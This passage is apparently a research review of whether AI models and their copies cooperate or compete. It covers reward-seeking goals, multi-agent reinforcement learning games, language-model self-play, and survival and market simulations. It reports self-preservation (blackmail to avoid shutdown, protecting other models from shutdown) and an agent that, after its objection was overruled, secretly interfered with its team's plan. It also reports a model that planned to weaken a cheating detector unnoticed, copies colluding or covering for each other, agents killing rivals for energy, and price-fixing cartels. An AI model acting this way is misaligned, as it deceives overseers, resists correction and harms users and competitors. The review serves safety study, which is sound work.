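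The post ends with tentative odds for near-future models that seek reward: 55% that such a model wants reward only for its own episode, 25% that it wants reward more widely and protects that goal from training, and 20% that it wants reward more widely but doesn't protect the goal. These odds only slightly favour selfish copies, and they don't cover models that don't seek reward.

Developers' choice of which models to deploy may also favour a different kind of goal. Mallen describes an "honest test", in which a developer truthfully offers an AI control of its own training in a sealed environment. An AI that wants only its current reward should set that reward to the maximum, even though it knows the developer may then refuse to deploy it. An AI that wants influence would decline, to avoid exposing itself. If developers keep discarding or retraining models that fail such tests, they may remove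 a model whose copies would have reported each other and end up with one whose copies cover for each other.

### Meinke's case for a wider goal

In a reply to a post, Alex Meinke, a researcher at the safety organisation Apollo Research, disputes two arguments it makes for expecting self-referring goals. One starts from pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text of every kind. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes the view that a model learns to simulate many characters this way, and that later training selects and refines one of them, the assistant. The argument is that characters in human writing usually want things for themselves, so the assistant might too.

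Meinke answers that the same reasoning could equally favour goals about the real world. A character who values reward may also value it beyond the current run. The texts may encourage a broad idea of the self because, according to the post on episodes, they tend to refer to an AI in the singular, by the model's name. Some developers then train every copy to have the same character.

Meinke cites a model that had learned to cheat for reward in an experiment. When researchers asked it to write instructions for a classifier that would detect such cheating, the model reasoned about how to weaken the instructions without being noticed. The classifier would not have affected the model's own episode, so Meinke concludes that the model wanted future copies to get reward easily. But he calls this only mild evidence, and the post on episodes adds that the researchers had deliberately produced a model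 that cheats. The sabotage would also fit a model that opposes oversight in general, whoever benefits.

The other argument is that training with several agents forces each to look after itself. Meinke finds this plausible, but he thinks another kind of training has the opposite effect. An agent with a large task may hand parts of it to sub-agents, which are copies of itself, or may have to continue from a summary when its context fills up. In both cases it does better if it identifies with the other instances. Meinke expects that developers currently do substantially more of this training than of the adversarial kind.

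A commenter on *The Pando Problem* suggests that copies that had learned to see themselves as parts of a larger agent might still expect cooperation after a developer set them to check each other's work. A commenter on a post about *The Artificial Self* doubts that cooperation would carry over so easily, arguing that coding agents coordinate well because their designers gave them the same task, while a customer's shopping agent would share no task with a swarm of sales bots.

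The two sides may disagree more about how trainers will give out rewards than about what training does. If a team of sub-agents shares one reward, their work counts as a single episode under Mallen's definition. A copy that wants reward only for its episode will then help its sub-agents as readily as a copy that wants success for all copies, so trainers can't tell from good teamwork which goal the model has. The difference would appear later if the same copies had separate rewards and only one could succeed.

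### Evidence from experiments

Reinforcement learning can make a model seek reward more. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two copies of a model on invented documents. In one copy's documents, the grader that scores the model's work prefers one style of code, and another authority, such as the user or OpenAI's leadership, prefers a different style. The other copy's documents reverse these preferences. If the two copies then write code in different styles, the difference shows which authority the model follows.

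Højmark and colleagues ran this test on snapshots of OpenAI's o3 from a training run without safety training. Later snapshots sided with the grader more than earlier ones did, while their preferences between the other authorities changed little. The later snapshots' honesty also depended much more on what they believed the grader rewarded. However, the test cannot show whether they wanted high scores for themselves or for every copy, since either goal would lead them to follow the grader. Højmark and colleagues also count a model as reward-seeking whether it values approval in itself or as a means to something else.

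Replacing a model tests this more directly. In June 2025, Anthropic reported that models in fictional company scenarios would blackmail a user to avoid being shut down. Some models resisted replacement even when the successor would share their goal. A model with an impersonal goal has no reason to resist in that case, unless it doubts that the successor will pursue the goal as well as it would. So these models may have wanted to carry out the task themselves, or simply to keep running.

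The result is weaker evidence about copies, because the successor was a different model. A model that resists such a successor might still let its own copy replace it, as Hao and Ho's shutdown questions suggest.

In a follow-up study, *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) note that Anthropic has since reported substantial progress on the original blackmail tests. In one of their new scenarios, an AI agent works for a team that plans to remove a model's representations of its own inner states. The agent has objected that the model would lose the ability to withdraw its consent, but the team has overruled it.

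Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with the plan in 19 of 20 runs, 11 times secretly. Most of the other models also interfered in some runs, but they almost always told the team. An agent that wanted only approval for its own work would have had little reason to interfere.

This suggests that a model can act on behalf of another model, but the scenario made that outcome more likely. It supplied the earlier objections, so Gemini may have been continuing the role it found in the records. Gemini also remarked in 12 of the 20 runs that it might be in a test. Lynch and colleagues were searching for failures and adjusted the scenario to particular models, including Gemini, so the rates do not show how often this would happen in ordinary use.

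Other findings count against the view that models care only about their own success. Potter and colleagues (2026) found that models sometimes protected other models from shutdown. The August 2026 investigation by the evaluator METR and Redwood Research reported that instances of an OpenAI model pooled their answers when their tasks were compatible. Ajeya Cotra, one of its authors, discusses the investigation in Dwarkesh Podcast's *Inside the OpenAI agent swarm that hacked Hugging Face*.

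Pooling answers is weaker evidence of a shared goal than protecting another model from shutdown. Purely selfish copies would also share what they know if each gained from the exchange and none lost by another's success. Protecting another model usually brings the protector no reward, so it is harder to explain as an attempt to get reward on its own episode. A wish for influence in deployment could explain it, but only if the protected model runs on the same weights or is otherwise useful to the protector.

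### A self with movable boundaries

The phrase "any copy of me" has a definite meaning only if a model has a settled idea of what it is. *The Artificial Self* (2026) argues that an AI could coherently identify with its running instance, its model or its persona (the character it presents). Models generally prefer coherent identities, but different models tend to prefer different ones. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, occasionally expresses concern about the end of a conversation, which the post on episodes takes as a sign that it partly identifies with the instance.

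A model's idea of itself is also easy to shift. *The Artificial Self* reports that expectations about identity can affect a model even through conversation about seemingly unrelated subjects. Fine-tuning can shift it too, as in Hao and Ho's experiment. Two copies of one model could therefore compete with different ideas of who counts as "me". If one identified with the weights and the other with its own process, the first would accept either copy winning, so the second could win unopposed.

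Goals may also change after training. If copies share notes or a memory, a copy that adopts a new goal can pass it on to the others. Redwood Research cites xAI's chatbot Grok, which for a time often called itself "MechaHitler" as the trait spread through its posts on X.

An AI that wants reward for one episode may come to want it for every copy especially easily, because it has to change only what it counts as itself. The post on episodes argues that a selfish copy might not resist this change, since a slight concern for other copies hardly affects what it does in its current episode. The post also speculates that an AI might find the boundary between episodes arbitrary if it thought about it. Continued training during deployment could have the opposite effect if the developer kept scoring each copy on its own part of a shared task.

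## What do agents trained by reinforcement learning do to their rivals?

An agent's behavior toward a rival is easier to observe than its goals. Researchers have long trained agents in games where one can gain at another's expense, usually without rewarding any particular way of treating the opponent.

In multi-agent reinforcement learning, two or more agents act in the same environment and each learns from its own reward. Because the other agents are learning too, a move that used to work may stop working. Separately trained agents each have their own network and treat the others as part of their surroundings. Only self-play trains an agent against current or past copies of itself, and one set of weights may play every side.

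### Apples and a beam

Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, studied separately trained learners in a game called Gathering. Two players move around a grid and collect apples worth 1 point each. A new apple appears some time after a player takes one. Each player can also fire a beam straight ahead, and two hits remove the other player for a set number of steps. Removing a rival earns no points, so the only reason to do it is to have the apples to oneself for a while.

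Leibo and colleagues varied how quickly apples grew back and how long a player stayed out of the game. They trained agents for 40 million steps in each setting and measured how often they fired. Agents learned to fire more often when apples were scarcer or players stayed out longer. These differences appeared early in training. Where the firing rate changed later, it almost always rose.

Whether attacking a rival is worthwhile depends on both how many apples grow and how long the rival stays out. As a rough example, suppose a player can pick at most 20 apples in 100 steps, and the field grows 10 in that time. Two players get 5 each, while a player alone gets all 10, so removing the rival for 50 steps gains 2.5 apples. If lining up the shots takes 10 steps, the player gives up half an apple, so the attack is worthwhile. If the rival stays out for only 5 steps, the gain is a quarter of an apple,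 which is less than the player gave up. If the field grows 40 apples, each player can pick 20 even with the other there, so removing the rival gains nothing.

Leibo and colleagues matched agents trained with plentiful apples and agents trained with scarce apples against each other to see what kind of game they were in. When a setting produced a dilemma, it was usually a prisoner's dilemma. An attacker facing a peaceful player got nearly all the apples. Two attackers kept removing each other, but each had some time alone on the field, which a peaceful player facing an attacker never had. Attacking was therefore better whatever the other player did, as in the fight over the prize of 100.

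Each agent in Gathering had its own small network, usually with two hidden layers of 32 units, and shared no weights with the others. The agents had the same design and learned by the same rule, but they were not copies, and none could reason that its rival would do as it did.

### When a larger network attacks more, and when it attacks less

In the second game, Wolfpack, two wolves chase a prey. When one wolf touches the prey, every wolf within a set distance gets a reward, which is larger if both are there. Agents learned to hunt together more often when the bonus for a joint catch was larger and when the set distance was longer. Some pairs met first and then hunted, while in others one wolf found the prey and waited for its partner.

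Leibo and colleagues then varied the size of the agents' networks. Agents with larger networks attacked more in Gathering and cooperated more in Wolfpack. They explain that in both games the extra capacity went into the behaviour that was harder to learn because it needed more coordination. In Gathering, an agent can pick apples with little regard to where its rival is, but it has to track the rival and aim to hit it with a beam. In Wolfpack, hunting alone is the simple policy, and hunting together requires each wolf to keep track of the other.

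This is a reason to doubt any general claim that more capable agents are either more hostile or less hostile. Networks of this size are also tiny compared with a language model, which can presumably learn either policy easily.

More patient agents, which gave more weight to later rewards, attacked more in Gathering, probably because an attacker benefits only after its rival has gone. With a discount factor of 0.99, an apple 50 steps away counts for 61% as much as an apple now, but with a factor of 0.9 it would count for only about 0.5%. When apples were very plentiful, even patient agents did not learn to attack. Patient agents also hunted alone more often in Wolfpack, which the delayed benefit of attacking cannot explain.

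### Wrestling with earlier versions

Bansal, Pachocki and colleagues (2017), in *Emergent Complexity via Multi-Agent Competition*, trained simulated bodies to compete in a three-dimensional world. The bodies were a humanoid with 17 joints it could move and a four-legged "ant" with 8. In the sumo contest, an agent won by knocking its opponent down or pushing it out of the ring. The winner received 1,000 points and the loser lost 1,000. In a draw, both lost 1,000, so two agents that left each other alone each received the same penalty as a loser.

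Untrained humanoids cannot stand or win, so for the first 10–15% of training Bansal and colleagues also rewarded agents for basic skills such as standing up, then phased these rewards out. The agents learned many behaviors that the researchers had not directly rewarded. Humanoids took up a stable stance and butted their opponents with their heads. In one run, an agent learned to charge, and its opponent learned to step aside at the edge of the ring.

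When Bansal and colleagues ran self-play by pitting each agent against the latest version of its opponent, one agent often got ahead early and the other never recovered. An agent trained this way can also forget how to beat older opponents. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, it might go from rock to paper to scissors and back without improving. Bansal and colleagues instead drew opponents at random from earlier in training, so that an agent had to keep beating versions it had met before. They tried drawing from four different ranges of past opponents, and compared the results by having the trained wrestlers fight each other.

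| Opponents during training | Humanoid's win rate | Ant's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Latest version only | 25% | 34% |
| Any version from the last fifth of training | 40% | 36% |
| Any version from the last half | 63% | 36% |
| Any version so far | 35% | 50% |

Training against only the latest version gave the worst results for both the humanoid and the ant. How far back to go in choosing opponents depended on the body. This may be because the earliest humanoids fell over by themselves, so their opponents learned nothing, whereas even an ant that moves at random is hard to push out of a small ring.

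Training against past opponents does not always help this much. *Efficient Competitive Self-Play Policy Optimization* (2020) compared similar methods on RoboSumo, another simulated wrestling task. Agents trained against the latest, the best or a random past opponent all won between 49% and 51% of their matches with each other. But in the board game Gomoku, agents trained against random past opponents won 54% of games against those trained against the latest opponent and 57% against those trained against the best.

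An agent that trains against its own past versions still meets opponents from only one training run. Bansal and colleagues found that agents could overfit to the opponents they trained against and do poorly against agents from other runs. When they trained three humanoids as a pool, each meeting the others and their past versions, the best of the three beat the best humanoid trained by ordinary self-play. The pool made little difference for ants. *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) states more generally that the population an agent trains with determines which opponents it learns to handle. A model that has fought only its own copies may therefore be much better prepared for a copy than for any other opponent.

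### Two against one

With three or more players, an agent can also gain by joining forces with one rival against another. Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Resolve Alliance Dilemmas in Many-Player Zero-Sum Games*, call it an alliance dilemma when two players would do better as allies but each is tempted to cheat the other or afraid of being cheated. They generated 1,000 simple three-player games at random, and in 54% of them the third player could put the other two in such a dilemma by sticking to a fixed policy.

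One of their games shows how badly separate learners can fail. Each of three players picks heads or tails, and a player whose move differs from the other two takes the whole prize. Suppose the third player always picks heads. If both learners pick tails, the third player wins. The learners can take the whole prize between them only if one picks heads and the other tails, which is the problem of symmetry breaking again. Without a way to coordinate, their best shared policy is to pick heads three quarters of the time, for an average of 3/8 of the prize each. But each learner does better by picking tails whenever the other picks heads, so training pushed both towards always picking tails, and they won nothing.

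In a longer game called Gifting, three players start with five chips each. On its turn, a player must give one of its chips to another player or throw one away. Whoever ends up with the most chips wins a prize of 100, which is split evenly in a tie. A gift helps only the player who receives it, unless that player gives a chip back. If everyone throws their chips away, all three draw and get 33.3 each. Two players who exchange chips can beat the third and get 50 each.

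Hughes and colleagues trained three learners separately, and all three quickly stopped giving gifts. When the researchers replaced one learner with a program that copied another's actions, the copied learner found that its gifts were returned and began to give. The researchers concluded that reinforcement learning can take advantage of existing reciprocity but did not create any by itself.

They then added contracts. On every turn, each player could propose a deal by naming a partner, an action for that partner and an action of its own. If two players proposed the same deal, the game forced both to carry it out. When two learners could sign contracts and a third could not, the two soon settled into an alliance and the third got nothing. When all three could sign, their rewards fluctuated as they competed for a place in the winning pair.

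A milder version let players break their promises but fined them the value of the whole prize if they had not acted within six steps. At first, agents learned never to sign, because while they still moved at random they kept breaking their contracts and paying the fine. Hughes and colleagues had to make them propose randomly chosen contracts during training. The agents then learned to sign agreements, first not to give, which were easy to keep, and later to exchange gifts.

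The total in this game was 100 with or without contracts, so the 33.3 that the allies gained between them came from the third player. A contract that binds all the copies can prevent a damaging fight, but a contract between two of three copies may only determine which one loses.

### One language model on both sides

Self-play with language models comes closest to a contest between copies. In *SPIRAL* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025), a single model played both sides of tic-tac-toe, a simplified poker game and a negotiation game. A prompt told each side which player it was. The two sides had the same weights but different contexts and exactly opposed rewards, much like the red, blue and green characters that share a network.

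As in group-relative scoring, the training signal is a result minus an average, but here each side has its own average for each game:

A = R − b

Here R is 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss, and b is a running average of R, kept separately for each player. Suppose the first player in tic-tac-toe averages 0.2, so the second averages −0.2. If the first player wins, its moves get a signal of 0.8 and the loser's moves get −0.8. Training makes the winner's moves more likely and the loser's less likely, even though the same weights produced both. When Liu and colleagues dropped the separate averages, training became unstable, and the models gradually stopped writing out their reasoning.

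A model that plays against itself wins about half its games however good it gets, so Liu and colleagues measured its progress on eight separate tests, mainly of mathematics and science. The average score of Qwen3-4B-Base, a small model from the Chinese company Alibaba, rose from 34.0 to 44.5. Training against a fixed opponent worked less well, because the model learned to exploit that opponent's weaknesses and then stopped improving. *Stratagem* (2026), a successor to this work, likewise reports its largest gains in competition mathematics.

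These scores show that contests between copies can teach a model to reason, but they don't measure how it will treat another agent afterwards. Liu and colleagues left cooperative games to future work. In *MARSHAL*, Yuan, Xu and colleagues (2025) trained a related 4-billion-parameter model by self-play on tic-tac-toe, simplified poker and a small version of Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which all the players share one score. They then tested it on a harder version of Hanabi and in AutoGen, a system in which several agents work together to answer questions.

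| Games in training | Small Hanabi | Harder Hanabi | Accuracy in AutoGen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tic-tac-toe | 50.5 | 29.8 | 80.2% |
| Poker | 45.0 | 29.4 | 81.5% |
| Tic-tac-toe and poker | 24.5 | 11.5 | 80.3% |
| Small Hanabi | 55.6 | 33.9 | 81.5% |
| All three | 54.3 | 36.8 | 82.2% |

Yuan and colleagues conclude that a model needs cooperative games in training to do well on cooperative tasks, because the model trained on both competitive games (third row) was much worse at Hanabi than the one trained on all three games (last row). But the other rows make it hard to argue that competitive training damages cooperation. The model trained only on tic-tac-toe did twice as well at small Hanabi as the one trained on tic-tac-toe and poker. In AutoGen, the model trained only on poker did as well as the one trained only on Hanabi, and every trained model beat the untrained one, which scored 79.1%.

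Agents can also score low at Hanabi for reasons other than hostility to their partner. When Yuan and colleagues removed the penalty for long answers, the tic-tac-toe specialist's score at small Hanabi fell from 50.5 to 38.2, and it lost 20% of its games for writing too much, up from 10%. A poker specialist trained against a fixed expert scored zero at both Hanabi and tic-tac-toe because it had lost the ability to play anything but poker.

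### Scarcity and reciprocity in newer work

Agents can make scarcity worse even when they have no way to attack. In *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, Johnson (2026) studied language-model agents that repeatedly decided whether to try to use a shared resource. They did not know its capacity or how many other agents there were, and they had to give something up for every attempt. When the resource was scarce, reinforcement learning and using a mixture of models each made overload more common. Overload was less common when agents formed groups. According to Johnson, the ratio of capacity to the number of agents alone determines whether more sophisticated agents help or harm.

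The finding about mixtures is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's job queue, where agents built alike swamped the system because they all had the same idea. Copies would avoid whatever harm comes from mixing models, but not the effect of learning. An operator who knows the capacity can work out the ratio before starting the copies.

In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (2026), ordinary training led agents to cooperate. The agents trained against varied opponents and learned to identify their opponent during a game and respond in the best way. An agent that adapts like this is easy to pressure, because its opponent can choose to reward it only when it gives way. When both sides applied this pressure, they ended up cooperating. Hughes and colleagues' learners had not found reciprocity without help, but they played only each other in a zero-sum game, while the newer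 agents met a varied population and could gain jointly. Training an agent only against its own copies would provide much less of that variety.

### Is it aggression?

Leibo and colleagues use "aggressiveness" to mean the rate at which agents fire the beam, not hostility produced by competition. The attacks emerged, although nobody rewarded them, because attacking was the best policy in some versions of the game and learning algorithms are designed to find the best policy.

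Agents removed rivals when apples were scarce, and they needed patience to do so, which suggests that the beam was just a way of getting apples. If they had come to like removing a rival for its own sake, they should also have done it when apples were plentiful, and they should not have needed patience, since the pleasure would come at once.

What agents learned also depended on the actions designers gave them. A player in Gathering can move, turn, stand still or fire. It cannot offer to split the field, pay the other player to leave or promise to stay on its own side. Players in the other games cannot make such deals either.

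| Game | What a player can do to a rival | When it pays | What agents learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gathering | Remove it for a time | When apples are scarce and removal is long | To fire often in those settings |
| Wolfpack | Let it share a catch | When joint catches pay well | To hunt together in those settings |
| Sumo | Knock it down or push it out | Always | To charge, butt and dodge |
| Gifting | Give it a chip | Only if it gives one back | To give nothing |
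| Gifting with contracts | Bind it to an exchange | When the pair can beat the third player | To ally against the third player |

Rewards affected how agents behaved even when the actions available to them stayed the same. When Bansal and colleagues kept rewarding wrestling agents for standing up and staying near the centre, instead of phasing these rewards out, the agents learned to stand and walk to the middle, and agents trained mainly to win beat them easily.

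Still, "aggression" describes what happens to the player being attacked, and an operator whose copies lock each other out of a server loses the same amount of work whatever their motives. The motive matters for predicting what the copies will do next. If they attack only to get access to the server, they should stop when the operator adds a second one, but they may continue if they have come to value a rival's failure.

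### What would show a lasting disposition?

Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton's *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful* defines a spiteful agent as one that is intrinsically motivated, at least under some conditions, to frustrate what others want. An agent that fires only to get apples is not spiteful by this definition. The paper suggests several ways training might produce spite. If trainers keep whichever agent scores highest, harming the others always helps, and training could instill a liking for harm as a shortcut to a high rank. Spite could also be useful as a threat, because rivals give way to an agent known to take revenge no matter how much it loses by doing so.

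Some harsh habits could survive because they are never used in training. For example, agents might learn never to cooperate again after a defection. If no agent defects in training, none carries out the punishment, so training doesn't make it milder. The first accidental defection after deployment could then start a lasting conflict.

Macé and colleagues say that good tests for spite do not yet exist, partly because an agent sometimes has good reason to punish another. A useful first test would remove any benefit from attacking. An experimenter could move agents trained in scarcity to a field with more apples than two players can pick, and take an apple from an agent each time it shoots. An agent that kept firing would be giving up apples to harm a rival that did not limit how many it could pick.

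Even if a small network in Gathering kept firing when attacks cost points and gained none, this would prove little. It might be firing out of habit, because it had learned to fire whenever another player came into range. A language model is a better subject because the experimenter can explain the new rules and check that the model understands them. If it correctly predicts that the attack will cost points and gain none, and attacks anyway, habit is a less likely explanation.

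*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) reports how 25 models behaved in 38 games. The newest Google models cooperated until punishment became impossible and then always defected, so their cooperation looks like a tactic. Anthropic's leading models still cooperated 57% of the time in the final round of repeated games, when they had nothing left to gain by it, which looks more like a disposition. Such a disposition may not last from version to version, since cooperation fell from 50.3% to 1.5% across four generations of OpenAI models.

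A disposition should also carry over to situations with different means of attack. For example, a model trained to win at poker might later delete another copy's file during a task that both could finish. Showing that the contest caused this would require a second model with the same skills but no rival in its training. Bansal and colleagues made a similar comparison for balance. They exposed two agents to strong wind, one trained in sumo wrestling and the other trained only to walk. At the lowest wind force, the wrestler stayed up for 372 steps on average and the walker for 179. The wrestler had kept its balance from sumo, but because it faced no opponent in the wind, the test could not show whether it had also kept any tendency to push.

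Some evidence suggests that habits can spread this way in language models. *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) describes earlier research in which models fine-tuned on a narrow set of unsafe examples began to behave harmfully or deceptively in unrelated situations. Training on board games is much milder. In the examples Yuan and colleagues give, a sense of role carried over. Their tic-tac-toe specialist, told that it was on the negative side of a debate, set out to find a different answer and convince the judge. Clearer evidence of a spreading habit would be a model that still worked against its partner after the experimenter had told it that the two would share one score.

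## What do language models do when told that only one can win?

The agents in Gathering needed millions of steps to learn when removing a rival was worthwhile. An experimenter can tell a language model in one sentence that it has rivals and that only one competitor can win. This makes rivalry easy to study, but a model trained to follow instructions may compete just because the prompt describes a competition, so the results depend heavily on the wording.

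### Debate between copies

In *AI safety via debate* (2018), Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed setting copies against each other. Two agents take turns making short statements about a question, and a human judge decides which gave the more true and useful information. The researchers hoped that this zero-sum game would let people supervise answers they could not check alone. A debater that lies gives its opponent a chance to win by exposing the lie, and the researchers conjectured that lying is harder than refuting a lie.

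Copies suit this design because they are equally skilled, so neither should win just by being the better speaker. The design also protects against collusion. If each debater only wants to win for itself, no deal can benefit both. But two copies could still make a deal if they were content with either one winning, or if both wanted something outside the debate.

How models compete also depends on the judge. Attacking an opponent helps a model win only if the attack persuades the judge, so models will boast if boasting easily impresses the judge.

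### The Hunger Game Debate

In *The Hunger Game Debate*, Ma, Ma and colleagues (2025) tested how language models behave when told that only one can win. Several agents proposed answers to the same task over multiple rounds, and each could read all the earlier proposals. The ordinary prompt did not mention winning. The competitive prompt described the discussion as a zero-sum game with one winner and warned that the loser would "be removed from the platform". It also told each agent that its first priority was to complete the task.

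The rivals were different models, not copies of one model. The small group was Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4, and a larger group added six more models from the top of a public leaderboard. The most closely related models in the larger group were Claude Opus 4 and Opus 4.1, two versions from the same line.

The agents answered factual questions that required a difficult search, answered open-ended research questions, and wrote persuasive essays about social issues. Another language model scored their answers for four habits: flattery, inflammatory language, exaggerated praise of one's own proposal, and belittling opponents. Ma and colleagues call the combined result over-competition. For the research questions and essays, they also split each answer into separate claims, searched for evidence, and had a model rate each claim as true, partly true or false.

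| Task (four agents) | Measure | Ordinary debate | Survival prompt | Survival prompt and fair judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual questions | Over-competition | 0.07 | 0.19 | 0.08 |
| Factual questions | Accuracy | 0.24 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Research questions | Over-competition | 0.25 | 1.15 | 0.55 |
| Research questions | Factuality | 0.28 | 0.10 | 0.21 |
| Persuasive essays | Over-competition | 0.27 | 1.18 | 0.71 |
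| Persuasive essays | Factuality | 0.50 | 0.26 | 0.36 |

The survival prompt had a much larger effect on the open-ended tasks. Ma and colleagues suggest that agents have more opportunity to compete when there is no correct answer to converge on. On a factual question, finding the answer is also the best way to win, whereas an agent writing an essay might win by praising its own essay.

Agents praised themselves more than they attacked each other. Konrad's argument about sabotage may explain this, because belittling one of three rivals also helps the other two, while self-praise helps only the agent that writes it. Over-competition was also lower in the group of ten than in the group of four on every task, which fits his argument. But the six extra models may just have been less competitive.

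Agents given the prompt strayed from the subject more often in the essay task but less often in the research task. In the essay task, the similarity between their answers and the topic changed significantly over the rounds in 80.7% of cases, up from 14.7% in ordinary debate. In the research task, the figure fell from 25.4% to 17.5%.

A fair judge, which gave scores and advice after each round, reduced over-competition on all three tasks but also halved accuracy on the factual questions. Ma and colleagues think the judge's comments may have discouraged the guesses that a hard search requires. A biased judge, which praised its favourites regardless of what they wrote, led several models to flatter it. The agents seem to have put their effort into whatever looked likely to win.

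When the agents themselves voted for the worst proposal in each round, over-competition also fell, and the votes roughly matched the models' public rankings. But as agents dropped out, voters increasingly voted against a rival to save themselves. The people who graded their competitors in Carpenter's experiment had the same incentive.

After each debate, Ma and colleagues told every agent in the small group once that it had won and once that it had lost. When told they had lost, agents accepted their removal in at least 98% of answers, although they could have named a worse participant instead. This is hard to reconcile with a strong wish to stay on the platform. More likely, the models competed because the prompt described a competition. However, agents may also have accepted removal because they saw no point in protesting a final result.

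The models' own explanations are little help in working out why they over-competed, because the explanations changed with the result the models were given. o3 and Grok 4 usually blamed the rules when told that they had lost (86% and 88% of answers), but rarely when told that they had won (7% and 4%). Claude Opus 4 blamed the rules more often when told that it had won (42%) than when told that it had lost (2%). The survival prompt also introduced the single winner, the zero-sum description and the threat of removal together, so the experiment cannot show which of them mattered.

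### Selfish agents that attack their own type

Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Why Are We Moral?*, used language models to study how morality might have evolved among hunter-gatherers. Their agents lost health over time and regained it by collecting plants or hunting. They could also give health to each other, rob, fight and have children. Each run began with eight agents, two of each of four moral types: universal (care for everyone), reciprocal (care for those who care back), kin-focused and selfish. All eight ran GPT-5-mini, and the two selfish agents also shared a character description, so they were nearly copies in identical positions.

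In one run with scarce food, a selfish agent attacked the other selfish agent at step 2. It had reasoned that the other agent was "same type, most dangerous", would compete with it for the chance to reproduce, and had to be eliminated first. It kept attacking until step 9. At step 10 an alliance of other agents joined the attack, and a kin-focused agent killed the target. The alliance killed the first attacker at step 15.

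This case is weak evidence of how often such attacks happen. Zhou and colleagues ran the simulation 20 times, eight times in the standard setting and four times each with scarce food, less communication or hidden moral types. They call killing between agents "rare" and report it for the scarce-food setting, but they give no count. Selfish agents or their descendants survived to the end in 4 of the 20 runs. Attacks by selfish agents on each other explain at most part of this, since other agents also avoided or attacked them. In the run described above, a reciprocal agent had proposed at step 1 to eliminate both selfish agents.

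The attacker chose to fight rather than rob, which suggests that its aim was to eliminate its rival, not to take its food. Under the simulation's rules, an attacker loses 1 health point per attack and succeeds 60% of the time against an equally strong agent. A successful robbery gains 3 points, so robbing brings an average net gain of 0.8 points per attempt. A successful fight takes 6 points from the victim but gives the attacker nothing. Killing an agent with 20 points requires four hits, or nearly seven attempts on average. The attacker accepted a loss to remove a rival when food was short, much as the agents in Gathering did.

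A selfish agent also had a particular reason to fear the other selfish agent. The agents could see each other's moral types and were told in the prompt that these types reliably determined behaviour, so a selfish agent could infer that the other would not help it. The same reasoning would apply to a selfish agent running on a different model, so this was not hostility to copies as such.

The victim reasoned differently. It never fought back and spent its turns trying to arrange hunts with the agents that later killed it. Two agents with the same weights and the same character took opposite courses by the second step, so a copy that expected the other to act as it did would have been wrong.

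The prompts also encouraged conflict. Agents were told to stay faithful to their characters, and the form they used to record memories had fields for planning retaliation by robbing or fighting. Zhou and colleagues say individual agents behaved as they did because of their assigned characters, and are more interested in which types survive. In their test, GPT-5 inferred the agents' types from their behaviour with 89% accuracy.

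### Killing for energy

Masumori and Ikegami (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, gave their agents no character or goal. They based their simulation on Sugarscape, a 1996 model in which simple agents compete for food on a grid. In the prompt, they told the agents that an agent dies when it runs out of energy, and that agents can share energy with others or "attack and kill" others to take theirs.

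In the harshest test, two agents started side by side with 20 units of energy each and no food anywhere. Staying still used 1 unit per step, so they had about 40 steps of life between them. An attack gave the survivor the victim's remaining energy. The game was therefore close to zero-sum, but the agents could see only two squares in each direction and did not know there was no food. In many trials, they searched together until both died.

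Masumori and Ikegami list one model for each set of trials, so the two agents were apparently copies. In a variation, they added the sentence "You are a player in a simulation game" to the prompt. In a separate experiment, they told an agent to fetch treasure from the far side of an area of lethal poison.

| Model | Attacked | Attacked when told it was a game | Obeyed the order to cross the poison |
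|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83.3% | 16.7% | 33.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0% | 0% | 33.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0% | 0% | 33.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0% | 0% | 33.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50% | 0% | 83.3% |

Some agents announced what they were about to do. One wrote: "Apologies, but I need energy to survive. Initiating attack." But Claude 3.5 Haiku never attacked, and it gave energy to the other agent in 83.3% of trials.

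Masumori and Ikegami conclude that training on human writing gives models survival instincts, but only GPT-4o clearly fits this theory. If it were right, the models that killed to survive should also have been the most reluctant to die. Gemini 2.5 Pro killed in half the trials, yet it always walked into the poison when ordered to. Claude 3.5 Haiku usually refused to cross the poison, but it never attacked. Capability alone doesn't explain the attacks either, since GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 never attacked.

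They also suggest that GPT-4o attacked less in the "game" because its aggression elsewhere reflected a real survival instinct. But a model that was continuing a familiar story about desperate survivors would also change its behavior if one sentence turned the scene into a game. All the percentages are multiples of one sixth, which suggests only six trials per condition. If so, GPT-4o went from five attacks to one, and a difference that large would arise by chance about 8% of the time.

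### Vending machines that compete for customers

A market differs from these contests because rivals can all gain by keeping prices high. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents in business, runs a simulation called Vending-Bench 2 in which a model starts with $500 and manages a vending machine for a year. Anthropic reports that Claude Fable 5, which has the same weights as Mythos 5 but more safeguards, ended its best run with $5,680, slightly less than the $5,787 of the earlier Claude Opus 4.8. Neither model had a rival in this version.

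In the Arena version, each agent runs its own machine at the same location, which leads to price wars, according to Futurism. The web page *Andon Labs* quotes the prompt from a test of Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier model, in which the agents were told that only the most profitable would keep operating after a year and the others would be shut down.

According to Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*, Fable 5 was the only model to start price collusion when it competed against Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. In other business simulations, it formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs, compared with 4 of 12 for Opus 4.8. It also planned to make a competitor dependent on it for supplies so that it could dictate the competitor's prices. Andon Labs suggests that Fable 5 may have colluded more because it dealt with the other agents much more overall.

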